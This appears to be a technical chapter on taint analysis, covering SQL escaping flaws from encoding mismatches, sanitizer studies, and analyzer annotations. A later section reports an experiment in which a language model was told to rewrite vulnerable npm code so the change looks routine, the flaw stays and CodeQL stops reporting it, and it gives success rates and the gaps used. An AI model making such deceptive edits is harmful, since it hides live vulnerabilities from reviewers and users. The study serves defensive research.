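A program stores text as bytes, and an encoding determines which bytes represent each character. If the sanitizer and the receiving program use different encodings, they may find quotation marks and backslashes in different places.

Shift JIS, an older encoding for Japanese, shows how this happens. It uses two bytes for most Japanese characters, and the second byte may have the same value as a backslash. One such character is 表, an everyday character that occurs in the Japanese words for "table" and "surface". Its bytes, in the usual hexadecimal notation, are 95 and 5C, and 5C on its own is a backslash. Suppose the shop has a Japanese page in this encoding:

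```php
$mysqli->query("SET NAMES sjis");
$name = $mysqli->real_escape_string($_GET['name']);
$result = $mysqli->query("SELECT id FROM items WHERE name = '" . $name . "'");
```

The first line switches the database to Shift JIS but leaves the setting that PHP's escaping function uses as it was, for example at UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web today. For a visitor who searches for 表, the bytes develop as follows:

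```text
input             95 5C             表
after escaping    95 5C 5C          表 \
in the query      27 95 5C 5C 27    ' 表 \'
```

When a visitor enters the single character 表, the escaping function treats its second byte, 5C, as a backslash and adds another before it. The database reads the first 5C as part of 表, which leaves one backslash. That backslash escapes the closing quotation mark, so the string continues into whatever follows and the query fails. Setting the encoding with PHP's `set_charset` method fixes this by making the escaping function and the database use the same encoding.

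The same property of Shift JIS once caused a bug in psql, the PostgreSQL terminal that runs SQL typed by a user or read from a file. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2025) for version 17.3, psql corrupted file names that contained such characters and then couldn't open the files.

Valid UTF-8 avoids this accident because no byte of a multibyte character has the value of a quotation mark or a backslash, but an attacker can send invalid UTF-8.

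### When the library function is defective

In the cases so far, the trusted library functions worked as documented, and the program around them was at fault. In February 2025, however, PostgreSQL's developers announced that the quoting functions in their own client library could fail. The advisory, *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), lists `PQescapeLiteral`, `PQescapeIdentifier`, `PQescapeString` and `PQescapeStringConn`, the functions a careful programmer would have used.

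PostgreSQL's escaping functions mishandled text that isn't valid in its encoding. In UTF-8, the first byte of a multi-byte character indicates how many bytes belong to it. If those bytes don't follow, the character is incomplete, and one program may read the next quotation mark as part of that character while another reads it as a quotation mark. Freund explains in the note accompanying the code change, *Fix handling of invalidly encoded data in escaping functions*, that before the fix, psql could parse an escaped string incorrectly if the input contained invalid or incomplete characters.

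The flaw exposed an application to SQL injection if it built input for psql from the functions' results, but not if it sent the query straight to the database server, which checks the encoding itself. Whether the same function was adequate therefore depended on the sink, even with the same quotation marks around its result. The advisory also covers a narrower case, in which PostgreSQL's command-line utilities mishandled their arguments under certain combinations of Chinese and multilingual encodings. The project rated the vulnerability 8.1 out of 10.

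The new versions, 17.3, 16.7, 15.11, 14.16 and 13.19, check the whole input for validity. Functions that can report an error do so when they find invalid input. The others replace the invalid bytes with a sequence that can't end the quoted text and that the server is certain to reject. The PostgreSQL project says this works only if the function, the server and any program in between agree on the encoding, a condition the shop's Japanese page violated. The project also warns that software with its own quoting code may have the same weakness.

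A week later the project had to correct its fix. Two of the functions in the new code ignored the parameter that tells them how much of the input to use and read on to the end of the string. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2025) for version 14.17 call this "one serious oversight". If a program tried to use only part of a string, the rest could still end up in its query, and in unlucky cases the program could crash.

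Which component was at fault is debatable. Rapid7, a security company that investigated the flaw, describes the input as correctly escaped and blames psql's handling of invalid bytes. PostgreSQL's advisory attributes the flaw to the quoting functions, and its developers put the fix there. The quoting function and the parser fail the adequacy test in either case, because the test applies to the two together.

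Rapid7 found the problem while studying an attack on BeyondTrust's remote support software. In every scenario its researchers tried, an attacker could run code on the system only by also exploiting the PostgreSQL flaw. BeyondTrust called its own vulnerability command injection, but Rapid7 thought it was more accurately described as argument injection, the same category as the `--version` example.

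An application that used these functions with psql could become vulnerable or stop being vulnerable without a change to its own code, because the vulnerability depended on the installed version of the library. A list of function names doesn't normally record that version, so an analyzer that lists `PQescapeLiteral` as a sanitizer would have reported nothing either before or after February 2025.

### What studies of real sanitizers found

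Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues published the first good figures in *Saner* (2008). They examined sinks that received the output of a sanitizing routine in five popular PHP applications with hand-written sanitizers. For each sink, they computed a generous estimate of the strings that could reach it, which ruled out a problem at 73 of the 139 sinks. They then extracted the sanitizing code for the other 66 and ran it on a collection of attack strings. At least one attack got through at 14 of them.

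| Application | Sinks that received sanitized data | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Jetbox 2.1 | 7 | 1 |
| MyEasyMarket 4.1 | 50 | 5 |
| PBLGuestbook 1.32 | 5 | 3 |
| PHP-Fusion 6.01 | 67 | 4 |
| Sendcard 3.4.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 139 | 14 |

Balzarotti and colleagues had a working exploit for each of the 14, and 13 were new. They checked the remaining 52 sinks by hand and found them harmless. One sink in ten is a high rate for code meant to protect, but it comes from five programs the researchers picked because they contained such code.

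Some of the errors were tiny. MyEasyMarket tried to delete every character that doesn't belong in a web address, but its list of permitted characters included a dash between a period and an at sign (`.-@`). In a regular expression, that dash permits every character in the range from the period to the at sign, including the angle brackets an attacker needs. Other routines relied on incomplete lists of dangerous HTML, or deleted a forbidden word only once, which let the letters on either side join to form the word again.

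Most analyzers of the time did not recognize hand-written sanitization routines and kept reporting the flow. Balzarotti and colleagues thought this made errors in those routines harder to find, because programmers expected an alert wherever they had used their own sanitizer, so they took it for a false alarm and didn't check the routine again.

Weinberger and colleagues (2011) studied whether web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, could take over sanitization. Of the 14 frameworks they examined, seven sanitized output automatically. Four of these applied the same function everywhere, while three chose one to suit the position in the page. Nine of the 14 supplied sanitizers only for ordinary HTML and web addresses, at most. Yet nearly all of the eight large PHP applications in the study also inserted untrusted data into other positions, such as JavaScript code.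 Developers who moved those applications to a typical framework would still have had to write some sanitizers by hand, with the risks that Balzarotti and colleagues had documented.

Django, a Python framework, was among the four that used one function throughout. In ten applications built on it, that function wasn't designed for between 14.8 and 33.6 percent of the places where a page included data. One such place was a link in a genealogy program, where the developer had escaped the address for HTML, as in the homepage example. The percentages don't measure how many places were vulnerable. Weinberger and colleagues didn't determine which ones an attacker could reach, and developers had added their own sanitization in most of them.

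The study also describes a case that complicates the one-literal test. WordPress lets blog authors use images and most formatting in their posts, but allows anonymous commenters only a few kinds of formatting. Posts and comments appear in the same position on the page, and neither is supposed to be a single literal. Whether a sanitizer is adequate therefore depends on a policy for each group of users, much like the set *U* in Su and Wassermann's definition, and an analyzer can't infer that policy from the position.

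*ScriptGard* (2011) reports mismatches in a large project too. The commercial web application it studied, with more than 400,000 lines, used sanitizers that didn't fit their context and combined multiple sanitizers inconsistently.

Samuel, Saxena and Song (2011), in *Context-Sensitive Auto-Sanitization in Web Templating Languages Using Type Qualifiers*, presented a method by which the template language selects the sanitizer for each position, so the developer no longer has to. Analyzers have also moved from the single bit used by *Saner*'s underlying tool to labeled taint. But Rizk, Ben Hmida and Eshete (2026), in *TaintRadar*, still count the treatment of validation as an all-or-nothing barrier among the main weaknesses of static analysis. Their own system for PHP tracks safety separately for each vulnerability type.

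Context errors also occur in applications built on later frameworks. *DjangoChecker* (2020) describes a tool that follows tainted data through a running application and uses a model of the browser to determine where the data ends up. Its developers tested it on eight mature Django applications and found previously unknown flaws in seven.

The largest survey, by Klein and colleagues, collected JavaScript sanitizers from the 20,000 most popular websites. Of the 705 distinct sanitizers they could analyze, 88 (12.5 percent) were insecure in the position where the site used them. Ten of the 88 could no longer be tested. For 40 of the other 78, the researchers ran their own code in the page, which confirms about half of the verdicts. In most of the remaining cases, something outside the sanitizer blocked the attempt, such as other code that cut off part of the address. The rate is close to that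 of the five PHP programs in 2008, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of sinks and the other a share of functions.

Klein and colleagues also checked how many of the sanitizers would be safe in other positions. Of the 480 that sites used inside HTML attributes, only 87 handled all the characters that the security organization OWASP recommends for general use. Many of the others are adequate in their current position, because a value between double quotation marks is harmless if it can't contain one. If a later edit encloses the value in single quotation marks instead, a single quotation mark in the value can end the attribute early, even though the sanitizer hasn't changed.

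## Custom sanitizer annotations

Many programs contain custom escaping functions. Analyzers don't have these functions on their lists of sanitizers, so they flag code that uses them correctly. A team can stop these false alarms by writing a custom sanitizer annotation, which marks a function as a sanitizer.

An analyzer can't easily tell from a function's code that the function sanitizes its input. Escaped text still comes from the input, so an analyzer that follows the data into the function finds tainted data coming out. According to *Taint mode is now in beta*, Semgrep's basic version analyzes one function at a time, so its default of passing taint through unknown functions applies even to a team's own helpers. Only the Pro version follows data from one function into another.

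In *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection*, Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL on ten popular JavaScript packages, after a language model had added sources, sinks and missing links between functions. Of the 34 alerts, 13 were correct. In ten others, data traveled from the source to the sink, but the package sanitized it properly in a way that CodeQL didn't recognize. The other eleven flagged intended behavior, such as passing a user's command to the shell. Ten packages are a small sample, but a team with a similar share of false alarms from unrecognized sanitizers would have good reason to write annotations.

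### One annotation and three callers

Suppose the web shop has a helper called `clean`, which puts a backslash before every backslash and apostrophe:

```php
/**
 * @psalm-taint-escape sql
 */
function clean(string $s): string {
    return str_replace(["\\", "'"], ["\\\\", "\\'"], $s);
}
```

The comment above the function is an annotation that makes Psalm remove one kind of taint, here `sql`, from whatever the function returns. Every call to `clean` therefore becomes a barrier for SQL injection in the reachability condition.

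Before the annotation, two places in the shop called the function, and Psalm would have reported both:

```php
// Search by name
$mysqli->query("SELECT id FROM items WHERE name = '" . clean($_GET['name']) . "'");

// Item page
$mysqli->query("SELECT name FROM items WHERE id = " . clean($_GET['id']));
```

The alert for the search is a false alarm, because `clean` adequately protects a value between two apostrophes under MySQL's default settings with matching encodings. The alert for the item page is correct, because `0 OR 1=1` passes through `clean` unchanged, as it did in patch A. A developer may investigate the search, correctly find that it is safe and add the annotation, but the annotation also clears the alert for the item page, which the developer may never have looked at.

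A year later, a colleague adds a filter for categories:

```php
$mysqli->query('SELECT id FROM items WHERE category = "' . clean($_GET['category']) . '"');
```

By default, MySQL also accepts double quotation marks around strings, so the filter works in ordinary use. It fails for a category called `19" racks` because `clean` doesn't escape double quotation marks. The string ends after the 19, and the database reports a syntax error. An attacker could add their own SQL after the quotation mark. Psalm doesn't report the new code, so the colleague has no particular reason to read `clean`, which the shop has apparently used without trouble for a year.

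Psalm's `sql` kind combines two narrower ones: `sql_in_quotes`, for input that can break out of a quoted string, and `sql_unquoted`, for input that is dangerous outside quotation marks. An annotation that removes only `sql_in_quotes` would describe `clean` more precisely.

| Where the value lands | No annotation | `sql` | `sql_in_quotes` | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name, in single quotation marks | alert | no alert | no alert | yes |
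| id, as a bare number | alert | no alert | alert | no |
| category, in double quotation marks | alert | no alert | probably no alert | no |

The narrower annotation should preserve the alert for the item page. It probably wouldn't preserve the one for the category filter, since Psalm's description of the taint kind covers quotation marks in general, while `clean` handles only one type of quotation mark.

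If `clean` had simply called PHP's `real_escape_string`, the team wouldn't have needed an annotation. Psalm recognizes that function and checks whether its result is placed inside quotation marks, so it should have accepted the search and reported the item page. The `sql` annotation turns off that check for `clean`.

### How much one declaration covers

In CodeQL, a team declares a barrier by adding a row to a data file. GitHub introduced this option in April 2026 with CodeQL 2.25.2, and it works for eight groups of languages, from C and C++ to Rust. Before that, a team had to program the barrier in CodeQL's own query language. PHP isn't among the languages, but for a C++ version of the shop's helper, the file would look like this:

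```yaml
extensions:
  - addsTo:
      pack: codeql/cpp-all
      extensible: barrierModel
    data:
      - ["", "", False, "clean", "", "", "ReturnValue", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

The row applies to the function's return value in every check for SQL injection. Several other fields determine which functions match. The first two give the namespace and class, and are empty here because `clean` belongs to neither. The fifth can list parameter types, and if it is empty, the row matches every overload of the function. If the third is `True`, the row also covers any subclass method that overrides the original, including overrides written later.

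The corresponding table for barrier guards, `barrierGuardModel`, has an additional field for the accepting value. In GitHub's example, the program runs a visitor's input as a complete SQL query if `is_safe` returns true. To be adequate, `is_safe` would have to determine whether an arbitrary SQL statement is harmless, which is much harder than checking a name or a number. The row for `is_safe` would be the same whether or not it could do this.

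Teams can bundle such files into a model pack and publish it for other projects. This saves work if the projects share a library. But a row written for one program's `clean` also applies to an unrelated function of the same name in another program if the rest of the row matches. CodeQL combines the rows from all the files, so a project that uses the pack can add its own barriers but can't add a row that cancels an existing one. GitHub still classifies the format as beta and subject to change.

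Semgrep's equivalent is part of an individual rule:

```yaml
pattern-sanitizers:
  - pattern: clean(...)
```

A sanitizer pattern affects only the rule that contains it. A team with several rules for SQL injection has to add the pattern to each one, which is tedious but prevents it from applying to rules that nobody considered. The pattern matches the way the call is written, so two different functions called `clean` may both count as sanitizers.

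Pysa, an analyzer for Python, puts its declarations in separate model files. Here are two possible declarations for a Python version of the helper:

```python
@Sanitize
def shop.db.clean(text): ...

def shop.db.clean(text: Sanitize[TaintInTaintOut[TaintSink[SQL]]]): ...
```

The declaration with `@Sanitize` removes every kind of taint that passes through the function. The longer declaration applies only to data that enters through `text`, leaves in the result and later reaches a SQL sink. Pyre's manual, *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)*, warns that broad declarations can hide real flows. For example, a plain `@Sanitize` on Django's HTML escaping function can hide SQL injection, as single-bit taint does. The manual therefore recommends naming specific sources and sinks.

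Even so, the manual's examples of valid syntax include this line:

```python
django.http.request.HttpRequest.GET: Sanitize
```

In a Django application, `HttpRequest.GET` holds the URL's query parameters. The line removes all taint from them, so Pysa would miss any injection flaw that an attacker can reach only through those parameters.

Pysa can also exempt the sinks inside a function. In one of the manual's examples, a function displays a string only if the string is on a short list, and the model removes cross-site scripting taint from the function's parameter. If someone later edits the function to display the parameter again without checking the list, the model also suppresses the alert for the unchecked display.

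Psalm's *Security analysis annotations* describes a notation that covers every kind of taint except those listed, including custom kinds that other annotations define later. An escape annotation written this way could declare a function safe for a type of vulnerability that the team hadn't considered when it wrote the function.

Other Psalm annotations are more informative. One can make the escaping depend on an argument, for a function that escapes only if its second parameter is true. Another, `@psalm-taint-unescape`, marks functions that undo escaping, so that taint returns when a program decodes a value too late. For a function that checks input against a fixed list, the developer can write the permitted values into the annotation:

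```php
/** @psalm-assert-if-true 'name'|'price' $column */
function isSortColumn(string $column): bool {
    return in_array($column, ['name', 'price'], true);
}
```

A reviewer can compare this annotation with the function in a few seconds. Checking `@psalm-taint-escape sql` takes far longer, because the reviewer has to read the function and then find every query that uses its result.

### Annotations and suppression comments

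A developer could also have silenced the false alarm with a suppression comment. In Psalm, `@psalm-suppress TaintedInput` stops taint tracking at the statement or function it annotates. Placed on the search query, it would have cleared only the false alarm. The item page would have kept its correct alert, and the category filter would have triggered a new one.

Psalm can also suppress alerts more broadly than an annotation does. Its configuration can turn off a type of alert for the whole project or ignore paths through entire directories. Psalm also supports a baseline, a stored list of existing alerts that it no longer reports. A baseline would have hidden both original alerts, but Psalm would still have reported the category filter as new.

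Suppression comments are also easier to notice in code review than sanitizer annotations. The comment is next to the query, and its name makes clear that someone has overridden the analyzer. An annotation such as `@psalm-taint-escape sql` looks like ordinary documentation, and the change that adds it may not include any queries. When the colleague submits the category filter a year later, the reviewer sees a call to `clean` but not the annotation that suppresses the alert.

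An annotation also stays in force when the function's body changes. Suppose customers complain that the shop's emails address them as "O\'Brien". A developer finds that the email code also uses `clean` and replaces the function's body with `return trim($s);`, which only removes spaces and similar characters from both ends. This fixes the emails but leaves all three queries open to SQL injection, including the search, which had been safe. Psalm reports none of them because the annotation is still there.

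A suppression comment on the search would also have hidden that query's new flaw, since the comment, like the annotation, doesn't depend on the body of `clean`. With neither, Psalm would have reported the same alert for the search before and after the change, so nothing would have drawn attention to it. But the alert would have changed from a false alarm to a correct one, and anyone who investigated it again would have found the flaw.

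Psalm's annotation is directly above the function, so a developer who edits the body will probably see it, but a CodeQL row may be in another repository. Pysa reports an error if a model's signature doesn't match the function it describes. Renaming the parameter `text` would cause an error, but deleting the escaping would not.

The location also determines who can add an annotation. A coding agent that is allowed to edit `clean` can also edit the Psalm annotation in the comment above it. Semgrep rules, CodeQL data files and Pysa models are also text files, but a team can keep them where the agent has no write access. Agents can make this kind of change. In the experiment by Sajadi and colleagues, agents rewrote CodeQL checks to remove false alarms, although that was their assigned task.

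### Perl's taint mode

The same problem arose with a different kind of tool, Perl's taint mode, which works while the program is running. According to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, Perl attaches a taint flag to each value and stops the program with an error if a tainted value reaches certain operations, such as running a system command.

To clear the flag, a programmer matches the value against a regular expression and keeps the part that the parentheses capture:

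```perl
if ($id =~ /^([-\@\w.]+)$/) {
    $id = $1;    # no longer tainted
}
```

This pattern comes from Perl's security manual and permits only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, at signs and dots. But Perl clears the flag for any pattern. The manual says `/.+/` would be insecure because "it lets everything through, but Perl doesn't check for that", and it warns programmers that "you must be exceedingly careful with your patterns". According to another copy of the manual, Perl also clears the flag without any pattern when a value is used as a key in a hash, Perl's lookup table.

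Even a careful pattern may not suit the sink. The manual calls its example fairly secure because none of the permitted characters has a special meaning to the shell. If the shop's item page used the same pattern, a visitor could send the word `id`:

```sql
SELECT name FROM items WHERE id = id
```

The input contains only two letters, but SQL parses it as a column name, so it fails the one-literal test. The condition then compares the column with itself, so it is true for every item with a number, and the database returns all their names. The pattern also accepts `--version`, which `grep` treats as an option. Perl has a single taint flag for all purposes, so it would treat the value as clean in both the SQL query and the `grep` command.

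Psalm handles regular expressions more precisely. If a pattern is anchored at both ends, Psalm determines which characters it permits and removes only the kinds of taint that require others. If the pattern has no anchors, Psalm keeps the taint. One of its examples permits letters, digits, underscores, dots and hyphens, almost the same set as in Perl's manual. Psalm accepts the result inside a quoted string in XPath, a language for searching XML documents, but still reports it in a shell command because a value that starts with a hyphen could be interpreted as an option.

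This approach works only for some regular-expression features, and only when the program uses the test directly as a condition or compares its result to 1. It doesn't cover functions like `clean`, whose safety depends on a sequence of replacements, so those still need an annotation that Psalm accepts without checking.

### Annotations inferred by software

Writing annotations by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to infer them. In *Merlin* (2009), Livshits, Nori and colleagues presented what they describe as the first practical system for this. Merlin relies on a function's position in the program and on the assumption that most paths from a source to a sink are secure, and so pass through a sanitizer. It doesn't examine what the function does to its input.

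Any function that takes a string and returns a string is a candidate. Merlin then combines several constraints, two of which are especially important for sanitizers:

1. If data can travel from *a* through *b* to *c*, it is unlikely that *a* is a source and *c* is a sink but *b* is not a sanitizer.
2. It is unlikely that two functions on the same path are both sanitizers.

These constraints can conflict. If a path passes through two functions, the first constraint favors classifying both as sanitizers, while the second favors classifying only one. Merlin therefore treats each constraint as probable rather than certain and calculates the most likely role for every function.

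Livshits and colleagues tested Merlin on ten of the company's business applications at Microsoft, together with CAT.NET, a Microsoft analyzer whose own list contained only seven sanitizers. They checked the new entries by hand:

| Role | Inferred | Confirmed | Unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 114 | 67 | 40 | 7 (6%) |
| Sink | 186 | 75 | 62 | 49 (26%) |
| Sanitizer | 81 | 25 | 25 | 31 (38%) |

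Merlin was least accurate for sanitizers, where mistakes are hardest to notice because a function wrongly marked as a sanitizer makes alerts disappear. One wrongly marked as a source or sink usually produces extra alerts, which somebody can investigate and dismiss. Livshits and colleagues attribute the sanitizer errors to functions whose results depend on the situation, such as one that returns an item from a collection unchanged, whether or not it is tainted.

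With the confirmed entries, CAT.NET found 322 additional vulnerabilities, and the newly recognized sanitizers eliminated 13 of its 43 earlier false alarms. The researchers had already removed the wrong and unclear entries, so these results don't show what would happen if a team used Merlin's output directly.

Manual review can also miss errors. In a small demonstration, Merlin was given no initial list and inferred eight sanitizers. Livshits and colleagues describe the whole result as "absolutely correct", but three of the eight decode URLs. An analyzer that used this list would stop tracking data once it passed through one of these three functions, even though decoding can undo earlier escaping.

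Merlin's main assumption would also favor treating `clean` as a sanitizer, because the function takes and returns a string and the shop calls it on data passing from requests to queries. A program has the same structure whether the sanitizer it consistently uses is faulty or adequate.

*Inference for Ever-Changing Policy of Taint Analysis* (Chiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Amazon that starts from known sources, sinks and sanitizers, looks for similar functions and has people label the findings.

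Language models can read the code of a candidate function, which Merlin didn't do. SemTaint, a system for JavaScript by Ghebremichael and colleagues, leaves CodeQL's own list of sanitizers unchanged and uses a language model to check calls to outside libraries, whose code CodeQL normally excludes. SemTaint first treats any library call that CodeQL can't resolve as passing taint along. If an alert depends on such a call, the model reads the library's code and classifies the call as either passing taint along or sanitizing the data for that type of vulnerability. SemTaint then drops every alert that depends on a call classified as sanitizing.

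Across 162 packages, SemTaint needed such decisions for 449 of the 6,639 calls it had provisionally treated as passing taint along. With SemTaint's additions, CodeQL detected 106 of 162 known vulnerabilities that it had previously missed. SemTaint also checks that each function or call the model proposes exists in CodeQL's graph. This catches references to nonexistent code, but not wrong decisions about real code.

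One such decision hid a known vulnerability. SemTaint found nine of the ten cases that the researchers had set aside for tuning the system. In the tenth, it traced the correct path, but the model wrongly classified a library call as a sanitizer, which suppressed the alert. The flaw allowed an attacker to exhaust a program's resources and wasn't an injection, but the same mistake could hide an injection flaw. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that repeating the question isn't a complete safeguard, because Ghebremichael and colleagues had settled each of these decisions by a majority vote of three runs.

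CodeQL's existing barriers caused misses too. Four of the 106 vulnerabilities became detectable only with the barriers turned off. That number probably understates the problem, because the 106 exclude vulnerabilities that CodeQL could detect on its own without its barriers. In the four cases, something else was also missing, such as a source or a link between functions.

*Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) presents another system, in which a language model writes library models. These describe how a function passes taint along, so the analyzer doesn't need to examine the function's code. A separate program then tries to prove that the description doesn't omit any flow. If a flow is omitted, the analyzer stops tracking the data there, much as it would at a barrier.

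Their main example is a function that receives a web request and a log, writes the request to the log, and returns an error if it can't read the request. The language model proposes a single flow, from the request to the log. For this to be complete, three other flows must be impossible:

- from the request to the returned error
- from the log to the returned error
- from the log to the request

The checker rules out the first two because the function can return only fixed error messages or nothing. The third is harder to rule out, so the checker works out what the functions called inside this one would have to guarantee and checks those guarantees in turn. It finds that the logging function never modifies the request, which completes the proof.

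Kishor and colleagues tested 97 of these models in six large Go programs and proved them complete for 93 percent of the methods they covered. The models added no false alarms and let the analyzer prove nine security properties for which it had previously run out of time. The proofs assume, among other things, that the program contains no unsafe memory operations. They apply only to the version of the program that was checked, so the checker has to run again whenever the program changes.

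This method would catch a library model that wrongly left out the flow through `clean`, because the function's output depends on its input. It can't show that `clean` is an adequate sanitizer, since that depends on how each query quotes the value.

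## Edits that make the analyzer lose the flow

An alert can also disappear without any sanitizer. If an edit sends the data through an operation that the analyzer's graph represents incompletely, the analyzer stops tracking it there, but the running program still delivers the data to the sink. In the reachability condition, such an edit makes the path depend on an edge missing from *E*, whereas a recognized sanitizer adds a node to the barriers *B*.

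### What a library model leaves out

Data-flow edges are often missing at calls to library functions, which CodeQL handles with library models. According to Ghebremichael and colleagues, a typical package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, depends directly or indirectly on about 80 libraries. People who maintain library models by hand can't keep up with the registry.

Suppose a JavaScript version of the shop puts a visitor's search term directly into a query, and CodeQL reports it:

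```javascript
db.query("SELECT id FROM items WHERE name = '" + req.query.item + "'");
```

A developer then decides to accept codes such as `lamp/large` and splits them with a library, invented for this example:

```javascript
const code = itemCodes.parse(req.query.item);
db.query("SELECT id FROM items WHERE name = '" + code.name + "'");
```

An apostrophe before the slash still ends the string early, so the vulnerability remains. Now suppose the library's model consists of this row:

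```yaml
["item-codes", "Member[parse]", "Argument[0]", "ReturnValue.Member[size]", "taint"]
```

GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for JavaScript* explains the format. The first two fields identify the function, the next two specify where data enters and leaves it, and `taint` is the kind of flow, meaning that the output is derived from the input. This row covers `code.size` but not `code.name`, so CodeQL would treat the name as untainted and the alert would disappear. Adding a second row for `name` would restore the alert.

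If a function has no model, the result depends on the analyzer's default. According to GitHub's *Modeling data flow in Go libraries*, CodeQL assumes that no data flows through such a function, so users needn't declare library functions as sanitizers. This is convenient for a library's escaping functions, but CodeQL also loses the flow through unmodeled functions that only rearrange text.

Semgrep makes the opposite assumption about a function's result, but it can lose track of tainted values stored in a set. If a program adds a tainted value to a set and later takes it out, Semgrep stops tracking it unless the rule contains a propagator, a pattern which specifies that adding a tainted value taints the whole set.

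*WhyFlow* (2025) presents a debugger for such cases. A user who suspects that a flow is missing selects its two ends, and the tool builds a query to investigate it. The paper also describes a broader search that ignores library models and shows every flow that might exist. In the shop, this could reveal the path through `code.name`, probably among many paths that no data can take.

### Rewriting 172 vulnerable flows

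Cao and colleagues measured how easily an edit can trigger such gaps, whether by accident or on purpose. They started with confirmed vulnerabilities in npm packages, in which people had marked each source and sink, and kept the 172 flows that CodeQL reported. Of these, 105 involved path traversal, which lets an attacker make a program open files outside the intended directory. Another 60 involved command injection, and seven involved cross-site scripting. None involved SQL injection.

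The researchers gave each alert to Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic. The model saw the reported path and the functions along it, but not CodeQL's code or library models. Each attempt had four steps:

1. The model chose a place on the path and wrote a plausible maintenance reason for changing it, such as readability.
2. It rewrote the surrounding function, with instructions to keep the vulnerability, make the change look routine and leave CodeQL no longer reporting the flow.
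3. CodeQL scanned the package again.
4. One of the researchers checked by hand whether the data still reached the sink without effective sanitization.

They made three independent attempts per flow and got 514 valid rewrites. A second researcher rechecked every rewrite that had silenced the alert and a tenth of the others.

| Vulnerability | Flows | Silenced at least once | Rewrites | Silencing rewrites |
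|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 105 | 33 (31%) | 314 | 53 (17%) |
| Command injection | 60 | 11 (18%) | 179 | 16 (9%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 7 | 1 (14%) | 21 | 1 (5%) |
| Total | 172 | 45 (26.2%) | 514 | 70 (13.6%) |

In 63 of the 70 silencing rewrites, CodeQL no longer reported any flow of the same type through the function. In the other seven, a different flow still produced an alert in the function, so a developer would have had some warning.

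For comparison, the same model refactored the same functions without being shown the alert or told about a vulnerability. None of these 516 rewrites silenced CodeQL, although they changed a median of 14 lines, compared with three for the rewrites that did silence it. The three attempts on each function usually produced similar refactorings, so this group covered fewer possibilities. The result is still good evidence that routine refactoring seldom hides a flow by chance.

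Cao and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from editing with the alert in view. This is plausible, but of their two groups, the one that saw the alert was also told to get rid of it while keeping the flaw, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the alert from the effect of that goal. A third group that saw the alert and tried to fix the vulnerability would have been more informative about repair.

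The study excluded rewrites that added a sanitizer or removed the dangerous operation, which someone trying to fix a flaw will often do, so the 26.2 percent is not the rate at which honest repairs fail. A determined rewriter might also exceed that figure. The share of silenced flows was still rising with each attempt, from 13.6 percent after one to 21.1 after two and 26.2 after three, and all the rewrites together cost only about $23.

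The researchers also didn't build exploits for the rewritten programs. They showed that the data still reached the sink, so CodeQL should have reported it, but they didn't show that an attacker could still use every flaw. They themselves judged whether each rewrite looked like normal maintenance, already knowing whether it had silenced the alert. It is unknown how many of these changes a project's maintainers would have accepted.

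### Where the analyzer lost the data

For each of the 70 rewrites, Cao and colleagues restored one construct from the original code and kept the rest of the change. This brought the alert back in every case, which identified the gap responsible.

| Kind of gap | Silencing rewrites |
|---|---|
| The library model covers some parts of a function's result, but not the part the program uses | 43 |
| The model covers the function, but not this form of the call or its input | 21 |
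| The function has no model | 3 |
| The analyzer loses the data in the program's own code, for example because the target of a call depends on run-time data | 3 |

CodeQL thus already had a model for the function in 64 of the 70 cases. A team that checked only whether its libraries had models would have missed these gaps, as would a system that writes models only for functions without one.

All 43 cases in the first row came from the same omission, which affected only path traversal. Without them, 27 of the 514 rewrites, or about 5 percent, would have silenced CodeQL, so the headline figure depends heavily on one incomplete model. The rewrites might have been different if CodeQL had had different gaps.

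CodeQL followed data through ordinary code much more reliably. Passing a value through extra variables never silenced it in 45 attempts, and unpacking a value into named parts never did in 74. Storing the value in an object and reading it back silenced it once in 70 attempts.

Library models are a smaller part of the problem for vulnerabilities that CodeQL has never reported. Of the 106 that Ghebremichael and colleagues made detectable, 81 needed only additional sources or sinks. But if the analyzer has already raised an alert, it must have recognized both the source and the sink. An edit that leaves both unchanged can hide the flow only by breaking the connection between them.

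Cao and colleagues first ran their scans with CodeQL 2.22.4. When they repeated them with version 2.27.3, all 70 rewrites still silenced the analyzer. CodeQL's developers could close some of the gaps with small additions to the models, though they may have left them open on purpose to avoid false alarms.

The rewrites tended to add a step between the source and the sink. Across all attempts, the model added 839 lines, modified 1,171, and deleted only 203. If an alert disappears after a change that adds parsing or formatting but no obvious protection, a reviewer can undo that step alone and scan again. If the alert returns, the reviewer knows which operation to examine, but this doesn't prove the flaw survived, because the step might have made the data safe in a way the analyzer couldn't detect.

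### What a second analyzer adds

A team might run a second analyzer to catch what the first one misses. To test whether this works, Cao and colleagues gave their rewrites to two other tools without adapting them. ODGen is an independently designed taint analyzer, while njsscan looks for dangerous code patterns and doesn't follow data from source to sink. For each tool, the comparison included only vulnerabilities it had detected in the original code.

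| | ODGen | njsscan |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, among rewrites that silenced CodeQL | 32 of 43 (74%) | 19 of 33 (58%) |
| Missed, among rewrites that CodeQL still reported | 57 of 235 (24%) | 75 of 155 (48%) |

ODGen was about three times as likely to miss a rewrite if CodeQL had missed it. But in 31 of the 32 shared misses, the rewrite used the same general approach to path traversal, and the two analyzers lost track of the data for different internal reasons. Despite its separate design, ODGen had a weakness in nearly the same place as CodeQL.

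njsscan's misses were much less closely related to CodeQL's. Of the 30 rewrites that silenced CodeQL and that both other tools could be expected to catch, njsscan caught 12 and ODGen caught five. But njsscan also stopped reporting about half of the vulnerabilities that CodeQL still reported after a rewrite. Its alerts are therefore useful, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that the code is safe. Sixteen of the 30 rewrites (53 percent) got past all three tools, though with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval is 36 to 70 percent.

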